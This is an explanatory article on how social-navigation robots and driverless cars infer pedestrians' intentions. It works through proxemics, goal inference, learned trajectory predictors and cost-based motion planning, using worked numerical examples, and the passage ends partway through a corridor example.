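# How robots infer human intentions to move safely among people, and where the inference fails

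## What does a robot have to know about the people around it?

Social navigation is the branch of robotics that deals with movement among people, where a robot should avoid causing discomfort or inconvenience as well as avoid collisions. It applies to delivery robots on pavements, museum guide robots, hospital carts and, to some extent, driverless cars. How a robot should move depends on what the people nearby are about to do. People rarely say what that is, so the robot has to infer their intentions from how they move. An "intention" here is what a person is trying to do in the next few seconds, such as reach a door, cross a road or let the robot pass.

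A delivery robot is driving down an office corridor 2 m wide while a woman walks towards it from the far end. The robot keeps to its right, and there is a door on that side between them. If she is heading for the door, she will cross the robot's path; otherwise they will pass each other with a little room to spare.

The usual design breaks this encounter into four steps: detection, tracking, prediction and planning. In detection, software decides which of the distances and pixels from the robot's laser scanner and cameras belong to a person. RHINO, the museum guide that Burgard, Cremers and colleagues (1999) describe in *Experiences with an interactive museum tour-guide robot*, did this by comparing its range readings with a map of the building and treating whatever the map could not account for as people. Tracking links the detections from one moment to the next into one woman's path, with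 a speed and a direction. Prediction extends that path a few seconds into the future, and planning chooses a movement for the robot that fits the forecast. An error in one step affects the steps after it. If the tracker swaps two people who cross in front of each other, the predictor starts from a path that joins part of one person's route to part of the other's.

Some robots don't separate these steps. *Social robot navigation* (Alyassi, Cadena and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems that learn to navigate and reports strong results from end-to-end designs, in which a trained network turns raw sensor readings directly into motion commands. The network still has to produce a movement that suits where the woman will be in two seconds, but it contains no explicit forecast that an engineer could later compare with where she went.

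### Why reacting is not enough

A simpler robot would skip prediction and brake whenever someone came too close. Some arithmetic shows what "too close" would have to mean.

Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 m/s, needs 0.3 s to register a person and start braking, and then slows by 1 m/s every second. During the delay it rolls 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 m. Braking takes 1.5 s and another 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1) ≈ 1.13 m, so the robot needs about 1.6 m and 1.8 s to stop. In that time the woman, walking toward it at an ordinary pace of 1.4 m/s, covers about 2.5 m. To be stationary by the time she reaches it, the robot must start reacting when they are about 4.1 m apart.

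A robot that waits to brake until the woman is 2 m away meets her about 0.7 s later, still moving at roughly 1.1 m/s. One that brakes for anybody within 4.1 m won't hit her, but it will also stop for a man reading a notice by the wall and for a colleague who was going to turn off well before they met. In a corridor with steady foot traffic, it would hardly move. Driving more slowly helps a good deal because braking distance grows with the square of speed, although a very slow robot is a nuisance in a different way. At 0.75 m/s, the 4.1 m shrinks to about 2 m, and three quarters of that is the distance the woman walks before the robot stops.

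The calculation also assumes that she neither slows down nor steps aside. Most people would do one or the other, and a robot that could rely on this could act later. The robot also has to infer whether she will.

### Four kinds of inference

A robot first needs to know where a nearby person will be one, two and three seconds from now. Forecasting these positions from the person's recent positions and surroundings is called trajectory prediction, and the methods range from extending a straight line to large trained networks. The person's path depends on their destination, such as a door or the far end of a corridor, so the robot needs to know that too. It also needs to know their preferences: how much distance they like to keep, how fast they want to walk, and who they think should give way. Finally, it needs to know whether they have noticed it.

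Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, a survey of the field, put most of this into one formula. Each person or robot in the space picks the path τ with the lowest total cost:

c(τ) + λ · s(τ, others' predicted paths)

Here c is the private cost of a path, such as the time it takes or the number of sharp turns. The social cost s covers actions such as walking through someone's personal space, and the weight λ sets how much the social cost counts relative to the private one. The path must start where the person is, end at their goal, and avoid the walls and everyone else's predicted positions. In the survey's definition, the robot can observe other people's positions but not their goals, cost functions or weights.

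These unknowns differ in whether anyone can check a guess about them later. Positions are easy to check because the robot's sensors record where the woman is three seconds after the forecast, and the error is a distance in metres. Her destination can be checked some of the time. If she goes through the door, that is in the log, but if she walks out of sensor range or changes her mind halfway, the log doesn't contain her intended destination. Her preferences never appear in the log. She may pass at half a metre because she is happy with that distance or because the wall left her no choice. Researchers can ask her, but a questionnaire answer is a different kind of evidence from a recorded movement. They also can't separate her preferences from her destination using one short track. If she drifts towards the door side, she may want the door, or she may be making room for something she has spotted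 ahead.

It is harder still to infer whether a person has noticed the robot, and the formula has no term for this. In the formula, each person predicts what the others will do, which in effect means they have all seen one another. But a woman looking at her phone plans as though the corridor were empty. The turn of her head and a change in her pace are clues to whether she has noticed the robot, and a later swerve suggests that she has. If she doesn't swerve, either she missed the robot or she saw it and expected it to move.

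Probably this explains part of why so much research concentrates on positions. They supply their own answer key.

### How much distance people want

Researchers have measured preferences about distance for longer than the others. Personal space is the area around a person that others cannot enter without causing discomfort, and proxemics is the study of the distances people keep from one another. The figures that roboticists use most come from the anthropologist Edward T. Hall's 1966 book *The Hidden Dimension*. Hall began by talking to the linguist George Trager from different distances while Trager stood still. Whenever both agreed that Hall's voice had shifted, they measured the gap. This gave eight distances, which Hall later reduced to four zones, each with a near and a far phase.

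| Zone | Hall's figures | In metres | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | up to 18 inches | up to 0.45 | comforting, whispering |
| Personal | 1.5 to 4 feet | 0.45 to 1.2 | talk on personal matters, out to arm's length |
| Social | 4 to 12 feet | 1.2 to 3.7 | working together, impersonal business |
| Public | 12 feet and more | 3.7 and more | formal speech, strangers who are not involved with each other |

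By the braking calculation, the robot has to commit to an action while the woman is still 4.1 m away. That distance falls in the table's public zone, where, by Hall's account, people have not begun to deal with each other.

Hall compiled the figures by observing and interviewing healthy middle-class adults, mainly natives of the northeastern seaboard of the United States, many of them in business or the professions. He called the result a first approximation and warned that it did not represent human behaviour in general, or even American behaviour in general. In a later article, *Proxemics*, he explained that he focused on his own culture because he could seldom be sure he was correctly interpreting what he saw outside it.

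Later work has sometimes repeated the numbers without the warning. Lehmann, Rojik and Hoffmann (2020), in *Should a small robot have a small personal space?*, print nearly the same boundaries as the zones of "northern Europeans". In their own experiment, forty Czech speakers each walked up to a small humanoid robot, raised on a platform to near their own height, in three separate sessions. On average they stopped 48 cm away. The standard deviation between different people's averages was 11 cm, while the same person varied by only about 5 cm from one session to the next. So people seem to have a preferred distance that a robot could in principle learn, but one person's is a poor guide to another's. The 48 cm average deserves less weight, since the participants stopped to read instructions on the robot's chest, and the size of the print may have affected how close they came.

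Hall's zones may not apply to people walking past each other, since they describe mostly people who stand or sit and talk. If a robot 0.6 m wide and a woman 0.5 m wide keep close to opposite walls of the 2 m corridor, the gap between them is 0.9 m. The robot cannot stay out of her personal zone, but she would probably think nothing of it if a colleague passed that close. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) allows the zones to shrink in tight places. Its example robot calls out when a narrow corridor forces it inside the 1.2 m line, and in a lift both parties accept less room.

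### Safety, comfort and respect

Good behaviour requires more than keeping the right distance. Francis and colleagues list eight principles for a robot among people, and three ideas in the list are easy to confuse.

Safety means that nobody gets hurt and nothing gets broken. Physical safety can be measured by recording collisions and damage. Comfort means that people feel no annoyance or stress, so it depends on their reactions. A robot that rushes up to the woman and stops abruptly 30 cm from her shins hasn't hurt her, but it has frightened her. Jittery steering can also make people uncomfortable, even at a generous distance.

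Respecting what people are doing is a separate requirement, which the list divides between politeness and understanding other agents. Imagine two people talking 3 m apart, a distance at which Hall found that conversation depends on eye contact and that people crane their necks to see around obstacles. A narrow robot that drives midway between them stays outside both their personal zones. It endangers neither of them and may not even annoy them much, but it still interrupts their conversation. To avoid that, it has to infer that they are talking to each other. Similarly, a robot that waits at a comfortable distance from the woman, but in front of the door she wants to use, has to infer where she is going to avoid blocking her way.

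The three can also conflict, and the right balance depends on the task. Francis and colleagues mention a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, for which politeness matters less than arriving, and suggest that a robot might drive more slowly in a daycare than in an office with the same layout. In their scheme, such context sets the weights on the other principles, so the robot needs to understand the situation as well as the person.

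Researchers usually measure comfort and respect by asking people, and the ratings depend on who is asked. Researchers at the symposium behind the guidelines reported that people new to robots forgave fewer errors than roboticists did, and that the staff who looked after the robots every day forgave the most. These reports were anecdotal, but the guidelines cite studies with similar findings. A laboratory that tests its robot on its own members is therefore likely to get higher ratings than newcomers would give.

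### From museums to pavements

The first robots to work among the public in any numbers were designed mainly for safety. RHINO guided more than 2,000 visitors around the Deutsches Museum Bonn over six days in May 1997, moving at up to 0.8 m/s, too fast to stop instantly. Sometimes more than a hundred people surrounded it. Some visitors deliberately stood in its way, trying to force it out of the exhibition area, towards a staircase and towards hazards that its sensors could not detect. Burgard and colleagues, whose earlier robots had worked in offices among cooperative people, concluded that a robot's safety must not depend on how its users behave. That is sound advice for preventing injuries, but it fits poorly with how people ordinarily walk, constantly relying on one another to step aside.

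RHINO's successor, MINERVA, worked in a Smithsonian museum in Washington in 1998. *Probabilistic Algorithms and the Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot Minerva* (Thrun, Beetz and colleagues, 2000) reports that it covered more than 44 km in two weeks at up to 1.63 m/s, so the robot in the braking calculation is not especially fast. Both machines treated people as obstacles that do not react. As Mavrogiannis and colleagues point out, this works fairly well for avoiding collisions, but robots built this way tend to get in people's way. They also produce what researchers call the reciprocal dance, in which the robot fails to foresee a person's movement and does something surprising, the person reacts in a way the robot did not foresee either, and the two dodge back and forth. Later work added forecasts of where people would go, then estimates of how uncertain those forecasts were, and then models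 of how people respond to the robot.

By 2026, companies were expanding robot deliveries in cities. Starship Technologies, which had offered deliveries at more than 60 university campuses, was moving its fleet of 1,200 robots to cities (King, 2026, *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*). The Californian company Coco Robotics had built more than 1,000 robots, which had travelled over a million miles, according to Musa (2026, *Coco appoints Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations*). Its robots were due to start in London's Canary Wharf in October, then go on to Milton Keynes, Leeds and other towns (Browning, 2026, *Deliveroo signs exclusive UK robot deal with Coco Robotics*). ARLnow's *Delivery robots' presence expands in Arlington amid regionwide shift* (2026) reports that several fleets were also growing around Washington, D.C. The change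 of setting may matter more than the number of robots, because students on a campus are mostly young adults who see the same robots every day, while a city pavement has toddlers, people with white canes, and visitors who have never encountered a delivery robot.

Driverless cars belong in this history because they also have to predict whether a person is about to step out, and a mistake can do more harm. The two fields also share methods. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the survey, notes that prediction software for both cars and pavement robots often starts by estimating where a person is trying to go. Cars also encounter many pedestrians, their sensors record those encounters, and collisions with pedestrians are serious enough to be investigated. For some failures, especially those involving children, cars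 therefore provide evidence that small robots so far do not.

Evidence from cars bears fairly directly on where a pedestrian will go next, but much less on how close a small robot may pass or which of the two should give way. A road has lanes, crossings and rules about who goes first, and a pavement has few of these. People also have strong reasons to keep clear of a car that don't apply to a machine the size of a picnic cooler. Francis and colleagues observe that other road users may mistake a driverless car for one with a human driver, but few people will make that mistake about a delivery robot.

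## How does a robot infer where a person is going?

To forecast a person's path, a robot must assume something about how people choose their movements. Roboticists call these assumptions a "human model." In the simplest model, the woman in the corridor keeps walking at the same speed in the same direction. Other models add walls, a destination, preferences, or data from thousands of recorded walks. Each addition lets the robot predict something a simpler model would miss, but requires information the robot may not have.

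### Extending a straight line

The constant-velocity model predicts that a person will keep their present speed and direction. It calculates the step between the last two recorded positions and repeats it. Researchers usually take positions 0.4 s apart and forecast twelve steps, or 4.8 s. For a woman walking at 1.4 m/s, the model predicts a position 6.7 m further along the same line.

The model needs no map or training data, and it predicts a single path. It is sensitive to measurement noise, as Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) note in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*. If the tracker places the earlier of the two positions 5 cm too far to one side, the forecast is 60 cm off by the twelfth step, nearly a third of the corridor's width. Even so, the model outperformed the neural networks of the time in their tests, and it is still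 in use. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) describes a robot planner that uses the same straight-line prediction for people.

The constant-velocity model cannot predict when someone will turn, stop or set off. A man waiting at the kerb has a velocity of zero, so the model predicts that he will stay there. The worst forecast that Schöller and colleagues show is for a pedestrian who suddenly turned sharply, and they argue that nothing in the person's earlier track indicated the turn. If that's right, a robot needs information beyond the track to predict such turns.

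### Walls and other people as forces

Some turns have visible causes, such as a wall or an oncoming walker. In the 1990s Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, wrote these causes into an equation of motion. In slightly simplified notation, the velocity w that a person prefers changes according to

dw/dt = (v₀e − v)/T + Σ f(people) + Σ f(borders) + Σ f(attractions) + fluctuations

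The first term pulls the person towards their destination. It adjusts their present velocity v towards the velocity they want, which has speed v₀ in the direction e of the destination, over a time T of about half a second. The second term pushes them away from each person nearby, and the third from each wall, kerb or obstacle. The fourth draws them towards attractions such as a friend or a shop window, and weakens as their interest fades. The random fluctuations cover cases such as an obstacle that is equally easy to pass on either side, and people who depart from the usual rules.

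Each of these represents a person's motivation to speed up, slow down or turn, not a physical force, and is expressed as an acceleration. With the values Helbing and Molnár chose, someone standing still who wants to walk at 1.34 m/s initially accelerates at about 2.7 m/s². The push from a wall is 0.3 m/s² at a distance of 1 m and 4.1 m/s² at half a metre, so a simulated walker veers away well before touching it. People outside the walker's field of view count half as much as those inside it.

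A robot can run the equation forward for everyone in view at once, which gives one path per person and lets the paths affect each other. In Helbing and Molnár's simulations, walkers going in opposite directions formed lanes, and two groups at a narrow door took turns going through, as real crowds do. This is good evidence that the equation describes crowds, but weaker evidence that it can forecast one particular woman's path, since many different individual paths would produce the same lanes.

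The model needs a map, the positions of other people, and numbers for the strength of each force. It also needs the person's destination, which is what the robot is trying to infer. Helbing and Molnár regard the choice of destination as a separate decision that needs a different kind of model. Their walkers respond almost automatically to whatever is near them, so the equation can't represent a woman who sees the robot from the far end of the corridor and immediately decides to change sides. It also can't represent a woman who hasn't noticed the robot, because the repulsion acts on her anyway.

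### Inferring a destination from a detour

People usually walk fairly directly to where they are going, so a path that would be a detour for some destination is evidence against that destination. To turn this into a probability, the robot needs to know how strictly people avoid detours. Most work on the problem assumes Boltzmann rationality: a person chooses an action with a probability that falls exponentially with its cost,

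P(path) ∝ exp(−β × cost).

The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably the person takes the best action. Suppose the best path is the shortest one. If β is 1 per metre, an extra metre makes a path about 2.7 times less likely, and if β is 5 per metre, about 150 times less likely. When β is zero, the person chooses a path at random, and as β grows without limit, they always take the shortest one.

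Suppose a person crossing a square has walked from (0,0) to (2,0), with coordinates in metres. The square has two exits, A at (10,0) and B at (6,8), each 10 m from where the person started.

She has walked 2 m. If she is going to A, she has 8 m left, for a total of 10 m, so she has made no detour. If she is going to B, she has √(4² + 8²) ≈ 8.94 m left, for a total of 10.94 m, which is 0.94 m more than the direct route.

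Each exit gets a weight of exp(−β × detour), which is 1 for A whatever β is, and 0.39 for B if β is 1. The robot multiplies each weight by the exit's prior probability, which is how likely the exit was before the person took a step. If the priors are equal, they cancel out, and the probability of A is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.39) = 0.72. If β is 5, the weight for B falls to 0.009 and the probability of A rises to 0.99.

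After the same two metres of walking, the robot gives B either a better than one-in-four chance or a less than one-in-a-hundred chance, depending on how directly it assumes the person walks.

Now suppose she wanted B all along and walked the first two metres to get round a puddle. From (2,0) she heads straight for B.

| Where she is | Detour if going to A | Detour if going to B | P(A), β = 1 | P(A), β = 5 |
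|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m from the start | 0 | 0.43 m | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 2 m from the start, about to turn | 0 | 0.94 m | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| 1 m after the turn | 0.61 m | 0.94 m | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| 2 m after the turn | 1.33 m | 0.94 m | 0.41 | 0.13 |

With equal priors, both versions of the robot reach even odds at the same point, about 1.5 m after the turn, because β changes how strongly the evidence counts but not which goal it favours. The higher β causes trouble before that point, because a metre after she turns towards B, the robot using it still gives A a probability of 0.84 and may already have moved into her way.

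A high β also makes the person's observed movement outweigh what the robot knew beforehand. If four people in five leave the square by exit B, the probability of A after the first two metres is 0.39 when β is 1 but still 0.97 when β is 5.

The detour rule simplifies a calculation from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). For each destination, the calculation compares all the routes from the person's current position with all the routes from their starting point. The detour rule compares only the shortest route in each set.

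*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that works one step at a time, with a shopper in a grocery store as its running example. The possible goals are the locations of the groceries, and β can be 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. (These values can't be compared with the ones above because here β multiplies a squared distance.) The robot starts by treating every pair of goal and β as equally likely. After each step the shopper takes, it raises the probability of the pairs that made that step likely. To forecast, the computer draws a goal and a β according to these probabilities, draws a step, moves a simulated shopper, and repeats. It does this for a large number of simulated shoppers in parallel, 125 times a second. The result is a map of how likely the real shopper is to be at each spot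 at each moment, which suits a planner better than a single predicted path.

This method needs no recorded walks, but it needs a list of goals. Probabilities over the list add up to 1, so the robot still assigns a person whose goal is missing to one of the listed goals. If the woman in the square is going to a noticeboard at (4,0), she looks exactly like someone heading for exit A until she stops. *Goal-Oriented Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, by Wu, Ruenz and colleagues, presents a way to predict goal-directed walking without knowing the goals' positions in advance.

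The forecast also depends on how an engineer lists the possible paths. If a pillar is equally easy to pass on the left or the right and the engineer lists one path on each side, the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of one half. If the engineer lists one path on the left and three nearly identical ones on the right, the model gives the right side a probability of three quarters, although the person's choice hasn't changed. *LESS is More* (2020) proposes a correction that accounts for how similar each path is to the others. Ziebart and colleagues worried about the opposite problem. In their example, two of three equally good routes begin with the same turn. A model that chooses step by step gives each of those two a probability of one quarter and the third a probability of one half. They consider this an error because equally good routes should be equally likely. The better answer presumably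 depends on whether the two routes that share a first turn differ in any way the walker cares about.

Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes, but only random ones. A man may deliberately take a longer route every afternoon because it is in the shade. A model that measures only distance can fit his behaviour only by assigning him a low β or inferring the wrong destination.

### Learning the costs from recorded walks

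Inverse reinforcement learning tackles the man in the shade by working out what someone values, expressed as a reward function, from what they do. (A cost is a negative reward.) In the maximum-entropy form that Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, the engineer first describes every path by a set of features, for instance metres walked in the sun, metres walked close to a wall, and the number of sharp turns. The probability of a path is then

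P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z

where f holds the path's total for each feature and θ holds a weight for each feature. Z adds up the same exponential over all possible paths so that the probabilities come to 1. This is the Boltzmann formula with the cost left open. There is no separate β, because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β would. Paths alone therefore can't separate how much people mind something from how reliably they act on it.

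The computer finds the weights by trial and correction. It begins with a guess, calculates which paths people would take if the guess were right, and compares the feature totals of those paths with the totals in the recordings. Suppose people in the recordings walk an average of 0.5 m of each trip close to a wall, while the current weights predict 3 m. The difference, 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 m, is negative, so the computer lowers the weight on being near walls. It recalculates the paths with the new weights and repeats the process until the totals agree.

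Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere and makes every path equally good. Many distributions over paths also produce the same totals, so matching the totals isn't enough to choose one. The maximum-entropy principle is to choose the distribution that matches the totals and otherwise favours no path over another. This distribution has the exponential form above.

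Ziebart and colleagues first applied the method to drivers, using GPS traces of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh that covered more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as road type and the number of left turns. A year later, *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009) applied the method to people on foot so that a robot could plan around them. The method learns which features of the surroundings people prefer or avoid, not which coordinates, so the robot can keep using what it learned after somebody moves the furniture, or in a different building. The robot still has to infer the destination, which it does by Bayes' rule, as in the square. According to *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (Camara, Bellotto and colleagues, 2020), the priors come from earlier recorded walks or, where there are no recordings,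 from things like doors and chairs.

The method takes recorded walks and a map that marks the features, and it outputs a probability for each remaining route and destination. Its weakness is the choice of features. If sunlight isn't among them, no amount of data will explain why the man walks in the shade. The method also usually fits one set of weights to everybody in the recordings, so it assumes that steps deter a mother with a pushchair only as much as they deter the average walker, even though a single step is a serious obstacle for her.

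### People who change their minds

Both kinds of goal inference described so far normally assume that a person has one destination and keeps it. But people often change their destination, for example because they get a phone call, remember they need milk, or see that the queue is too long.

This assumption makes the robot slow to recognise a change of goal. Suppose the person in the square sets out for A this time, walks 6 m towards it, and then decides to go to B instead. Seen as a single trip to B, her walk already includes a 4 m detour. With β at 1, the robot therefore gives B a probability of 0.02 when she turns, and only 0.05 after she has walked a metre directly towards it. The odds become even after she has walked 3 m in the new direction, which takes her about two seconds.

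If the robot looked only at her last metre, it would immediately give B a probability of 0.75. But using only recent movement discards earlier evidence about everyone who hasn't changed their mind, and makes the forecast jump at every sidestep. Lu and colleagues allow both the goal and β to change over time. However, their update multiplies the old belief by the probability of the latest step and has no explicit term for a switch, so a long walk towards one shelf would probably still count as evidence against a sudden turn to another.

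In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that detects when a person changes goals. It helps the person cook one of 30 recipes and keeps several candidate lists of the person's past actions that might still matter. If someone making a salad reaches for the chocolate and none of these lists still fits a known recipe, the robot infers that the goal has changed. It then searches the earlier actions for ones that would also serve the new goal, starting with those that many recipes share. In their tests, this method found the new goal faster than methods that assume the goal is fixed.

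A person's goal is easier to infer when they are cooking than when they are walking. In cooking, the actions are distinct, the two partners take turns, and some ingredients rule out a dish, as chocolate rules out salad. A walker who changes direction may have a new destination or may only be avoiding a puddle. Ghose and colleagues describe a guide robot whose companion turns off towards an unexpected café, but their experiments involve cooking.

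### Neural predictors

A neural predictor learns from thousands of recorded tracks how a few seconds of walking tend to continue, without explicit assumptions about goals or costs. Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues (2025) reviewed work from 2020 to 2024 in *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* and judged that the field has moved almost completely from physics-based models to learned ones.

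The constant-velocity model outperformed several networks in 2019, including recurrent networks, which read a track one position at a time. Many of their successors use the transformer, which also underlies large language models. A transformer converts each person's past positions into lists of numbers, then calculates how much weight to give each position when interpreting every other one. This lets the network learn, for example, that someone approaching head-on affects the woman's next steps more than someone walking away behind her. Some versions also use a map that labels each part of the camera image as wall, door or bench.

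Many recent predictors give a set of possible paths instead of one. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in stages until a plausible path remains, so starting from different noise gives a different path. *DD-MDN* (2026), one of the leading predictors, uses diffusion and also estimates its own uncertainty, calibrating that estimate during training. It can work from only two observed positions, which matters when a robot meets someone coming round a corner. Its advantage over its rivals is small, and the paper reports that progress on the most common benchmark has levelled off since 2023.

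Two other approaches draw on models built for different purposes. *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2026) presents MoRE, which builds on work that treats forecasting as a language task. *Envisioning the Future, One Step at a Time* (2026) applies a general model of motion directly to camera images. The model performed nearly as well as specialised pedestrian predictors without training on their data.

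A predictor that can give only one path is prone to error where people's routes split. If half the people in a corridor turn in at a door and half walk on, the path with the smallest average error may run between the two routes, where nobody goes. *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026), which describes a compact network for robots, shows a milder form of this. When people turned sharply, the network got their initial direction right but predicted too gentle a curve. Predicting many paths avoids the compromise, but the planner then has to decide which of them to account for.

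Networks also learn the layout of the places in their training data, even without being given a map. Schöller and colleagues found that most tracks in one test scene ran vertically across the picture, while those in the other scenes ran mainly horizontally. Networks trained on the other scenes learned to predict horizontal movement and did badly in the vertical one. Researchers can reduce the effect by feeding in relative movements and rotating the training tracks at random, but a robot in an unfamiliar building faces the same kind of problem.

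Neural predictors do worst with the kinds of people who were rare in their training recordings. *Trajectory Prediction for Heterogeneous Agents* (de Almeida, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem using people doing different jobs in a mock factory, such as carrying a bucket or a large object, and cyclists and pedestrians outdoors. Telling the predictor which class a person belonged to made its forecasts more accurate in most settings. When training data were scarce or one class greatly outnumbered the others, the networks often did worse than a simpler method that uses a map of people's usual speeds and directions at each spot. A robot may therefore be better off with the simpler method during its first days in a new place.

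### Reading the whole scene

Vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, can use details that a track doesn't record, such as a man holding a door open or a woman with her hand on a lift button. They can do this because they have learned from pictures and descriptions of ordinary life. Engineers can also ask them directly about a person's intention. *Lightweight Visual Reasoning for Socially-Aware Robots* (2026) includes a test in which the model must judge whether a person near a robot is approaching to talk, is in a rush, or is waiting for their turn.

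*Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, a survey by Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026), lists outputs these models can give besides sentences, including scores for candidate paths, labelled maps, points to steer for, and general actions. It reports that the models take from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds to respond, whereas a robot moving among people needs to update its movements about ten times a second. In two seconds the woman in the corridor walks 2.8 m. Designers therefore tend to let the slow model set goals and priorities while a faster program keeps steering with the model's latest answer.

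Vision-language models' general knowledge doesn't yet let them read people's intentions as well as humans can. In *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning*, Lorenzo-Louis, Luvison and Ivaldi (2026) compared how well people and models predicted, from a service robot's viewpoint, who was about to interact with it. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. People beat small networks trained on body pose by 0.08 when shown only moving skeletons, and beat the vision-language models by 0.2 when shown the full video. Larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones.

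The comparison suggests that video contains a good deal of information about intention that people use and the models miss. The kinds of people these models can't represent are harder to identify, because the models' assumptions about people come from their training material and nobody writes them down. An engineer can find a wrong β in a configuration file, but has to test a vision-language model to find a wrong assumption in it.

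### Will this person cross the road?

Crossing a road is the intention researchers have studied most closely in these terms, largely for driverless cars. Whether a pedestrian will cross is a yes-or-no question, and the recording later shows the answer. A typical predictor takes about half a second of video from the car, extracts the pedestrian's position in the image, their posture, the surroundings and the car's own speed, and produces a probability that the pedestrian will cross.

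Which clues help depends on how far ahead the prediction has to reach. Vinkestijn and You (2026), in *GLANCE-LT*, analysed recordings from Toronto and compared people who later crossed with people who didn't. These are the shares showing each behaviour four seconds beforehand:

| Behaviour, 4 s ahead | Later crossed | Did not cross |
|---|---|---|
| Head turned to the road | 73% | 37% |
| Moving towards the road | 38% | 30% |
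| Standing still | 34% | 64% |

Trajectory predictors rely on movement towards the road, but this early it hardly distinguishes people who will cross from those who won't. If a person were initially as likely to cross as not, seeing this movement would raise the probability of crossing only to 0.56, while seeing a turned head would raise it to 0.66. About a quarter of those who crossed were not facing the road. A car needs several such clues at once, including the colour of the traffic light and whether other people are already crossing. Predicting four seconds ahead is useful in practice because Vinkestijn and You estimate that a surprised driver needs between 2.5 and 3.4 s to stop from speeds of 30 to 70 km/h.

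One system combines eight video frames into a single picture, with a red box around the pedestrian in each, and gives it to a vision-language model with a list of seven clues to check. The model answers yes or no, and the system takes the probability the model assigned to "yes". It then averages this probability with the output of a second model that uses only positions and speeds. The second model helps because the first is bad at using movement, which becomes informative in the last two seconds.

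A car's own speed can help predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025), in *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, improved accuracy by up to 19.8% with prompts that included the car's speed, its changes over time and wording about timing. Part of the benefit may come from the human driver. Drivers slow down when they see someone about to cross, so the recorded braking reflects the driver's prediction. A driverless car can't learn much from its own braking if it brakes only after predicting that someone will cross.

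The moving camera causes a more direct error by making pedestrians seem to move. *Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictor that fills in the missing frames when a parked van or another person hides the pedestrian. It uses the pedestrian's position in the image and the car's speed, and this false motion is one of its reported failures. If a car turns by 10 degrees per second, a man standing 10 m away slides across the picture as though he were walking sideways at 1.7 m/s. Unless the system subtracts the car's rotation accurately, he seems to be striding into or out of the road.

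Darkness hides many of the clues, because posture and gaze are hard to make out under street lighting. The usual datasets contain almost no night-time footage, so *NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026) collected dashcam footage from six cities at night. People judged 88% of the test cases correctly, compared with 79% for ChatGPT and 60% for Gemini, apparently because people make better use of the clues that remain.

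The other failure Liu and colleagues report occurs when a pedestrian suddenly changes behaviour. Newer systems cope with some of these cases. In *ACIT* (2025), a transformer correctly predicted that one hesitant pedestrian would stay at the roadside and that another, who changed direction at a junction, would cross. An older system got both wrong. These are selected examples, though, and the hesitation was visible in both. If somebody decides only after the half-second of video ends, the video contains no sign of the decision.

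Such cases also show that the label researchers use to score a prediction can differ from what the person intended. A woman who briefly intends to cross steps towards the kerb, sees how fast the car is coming, and stays where she is. A predictor that detected her intention was right, but researchers label her "not crossing" and so count the prediction as a mistake.

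## How does a robot turn a prediction into considerate movement?

After predicting where the woman in the corridor will be in two seconds, the robot still has to choose whether to carry on, slow down, move over or wait. Some of these choices delay the robot and others inconvenience her, so someone has to decide how much her comfort counts against the delay. An engineer usually makes that decision, sometimes without realizing it.

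### Scoring candidate movements

Many robots choose their movements by model predictive control, a loop that runs many times a second:

1. Generate a set of candidate movements for the next few seconds, each a sequence of speeds and steering angles.
2. Predict where the people nearby will be during those seconds.
3. Calculate a cost for each candidate.
4. Take the cheapest candidate and carry out only its first step.
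5. Measure where everyone is now, and start again.

*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) describes a controller, built for a hallway, that runs this loop 20 times a second. Each time, it compares 250 candidate movements over the next 3 seconds, using the constant-velocity model to predict where the person will go. Frequent replanning compensates for much of the forecast error, as long as the robot still has room to change course.

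The cost expresses what the engineer wants from the robot. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, who tried five predictors in one planner with 80 people, use

J = a_g · J_g + a_d · J_d + a_o · J_o

and add it up over the steps of the candidate. J_g is the squared distance to the robot's goal, so it rewards progress. J_d grows as the robot intrudes on people's personal space. J_o is 1 if any part of the robot overlaps a wall or other boundary, and 0 if not. The three weights, a_g, a_d and a_o, set how much each term matters.

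Suppose a cabinet narrows the corridor from 2 m to 1.5 m. The robot is standing 1 m short of the cabinet, its goal is 3 m ahead, and the woman is approaching from the other side. If the robot sets off at 1 m/s, the two will meet beside the cabinet with 0.4 m between them. If it waits 2 s first, they will pass each other in the wide part with 0.9 m between them.

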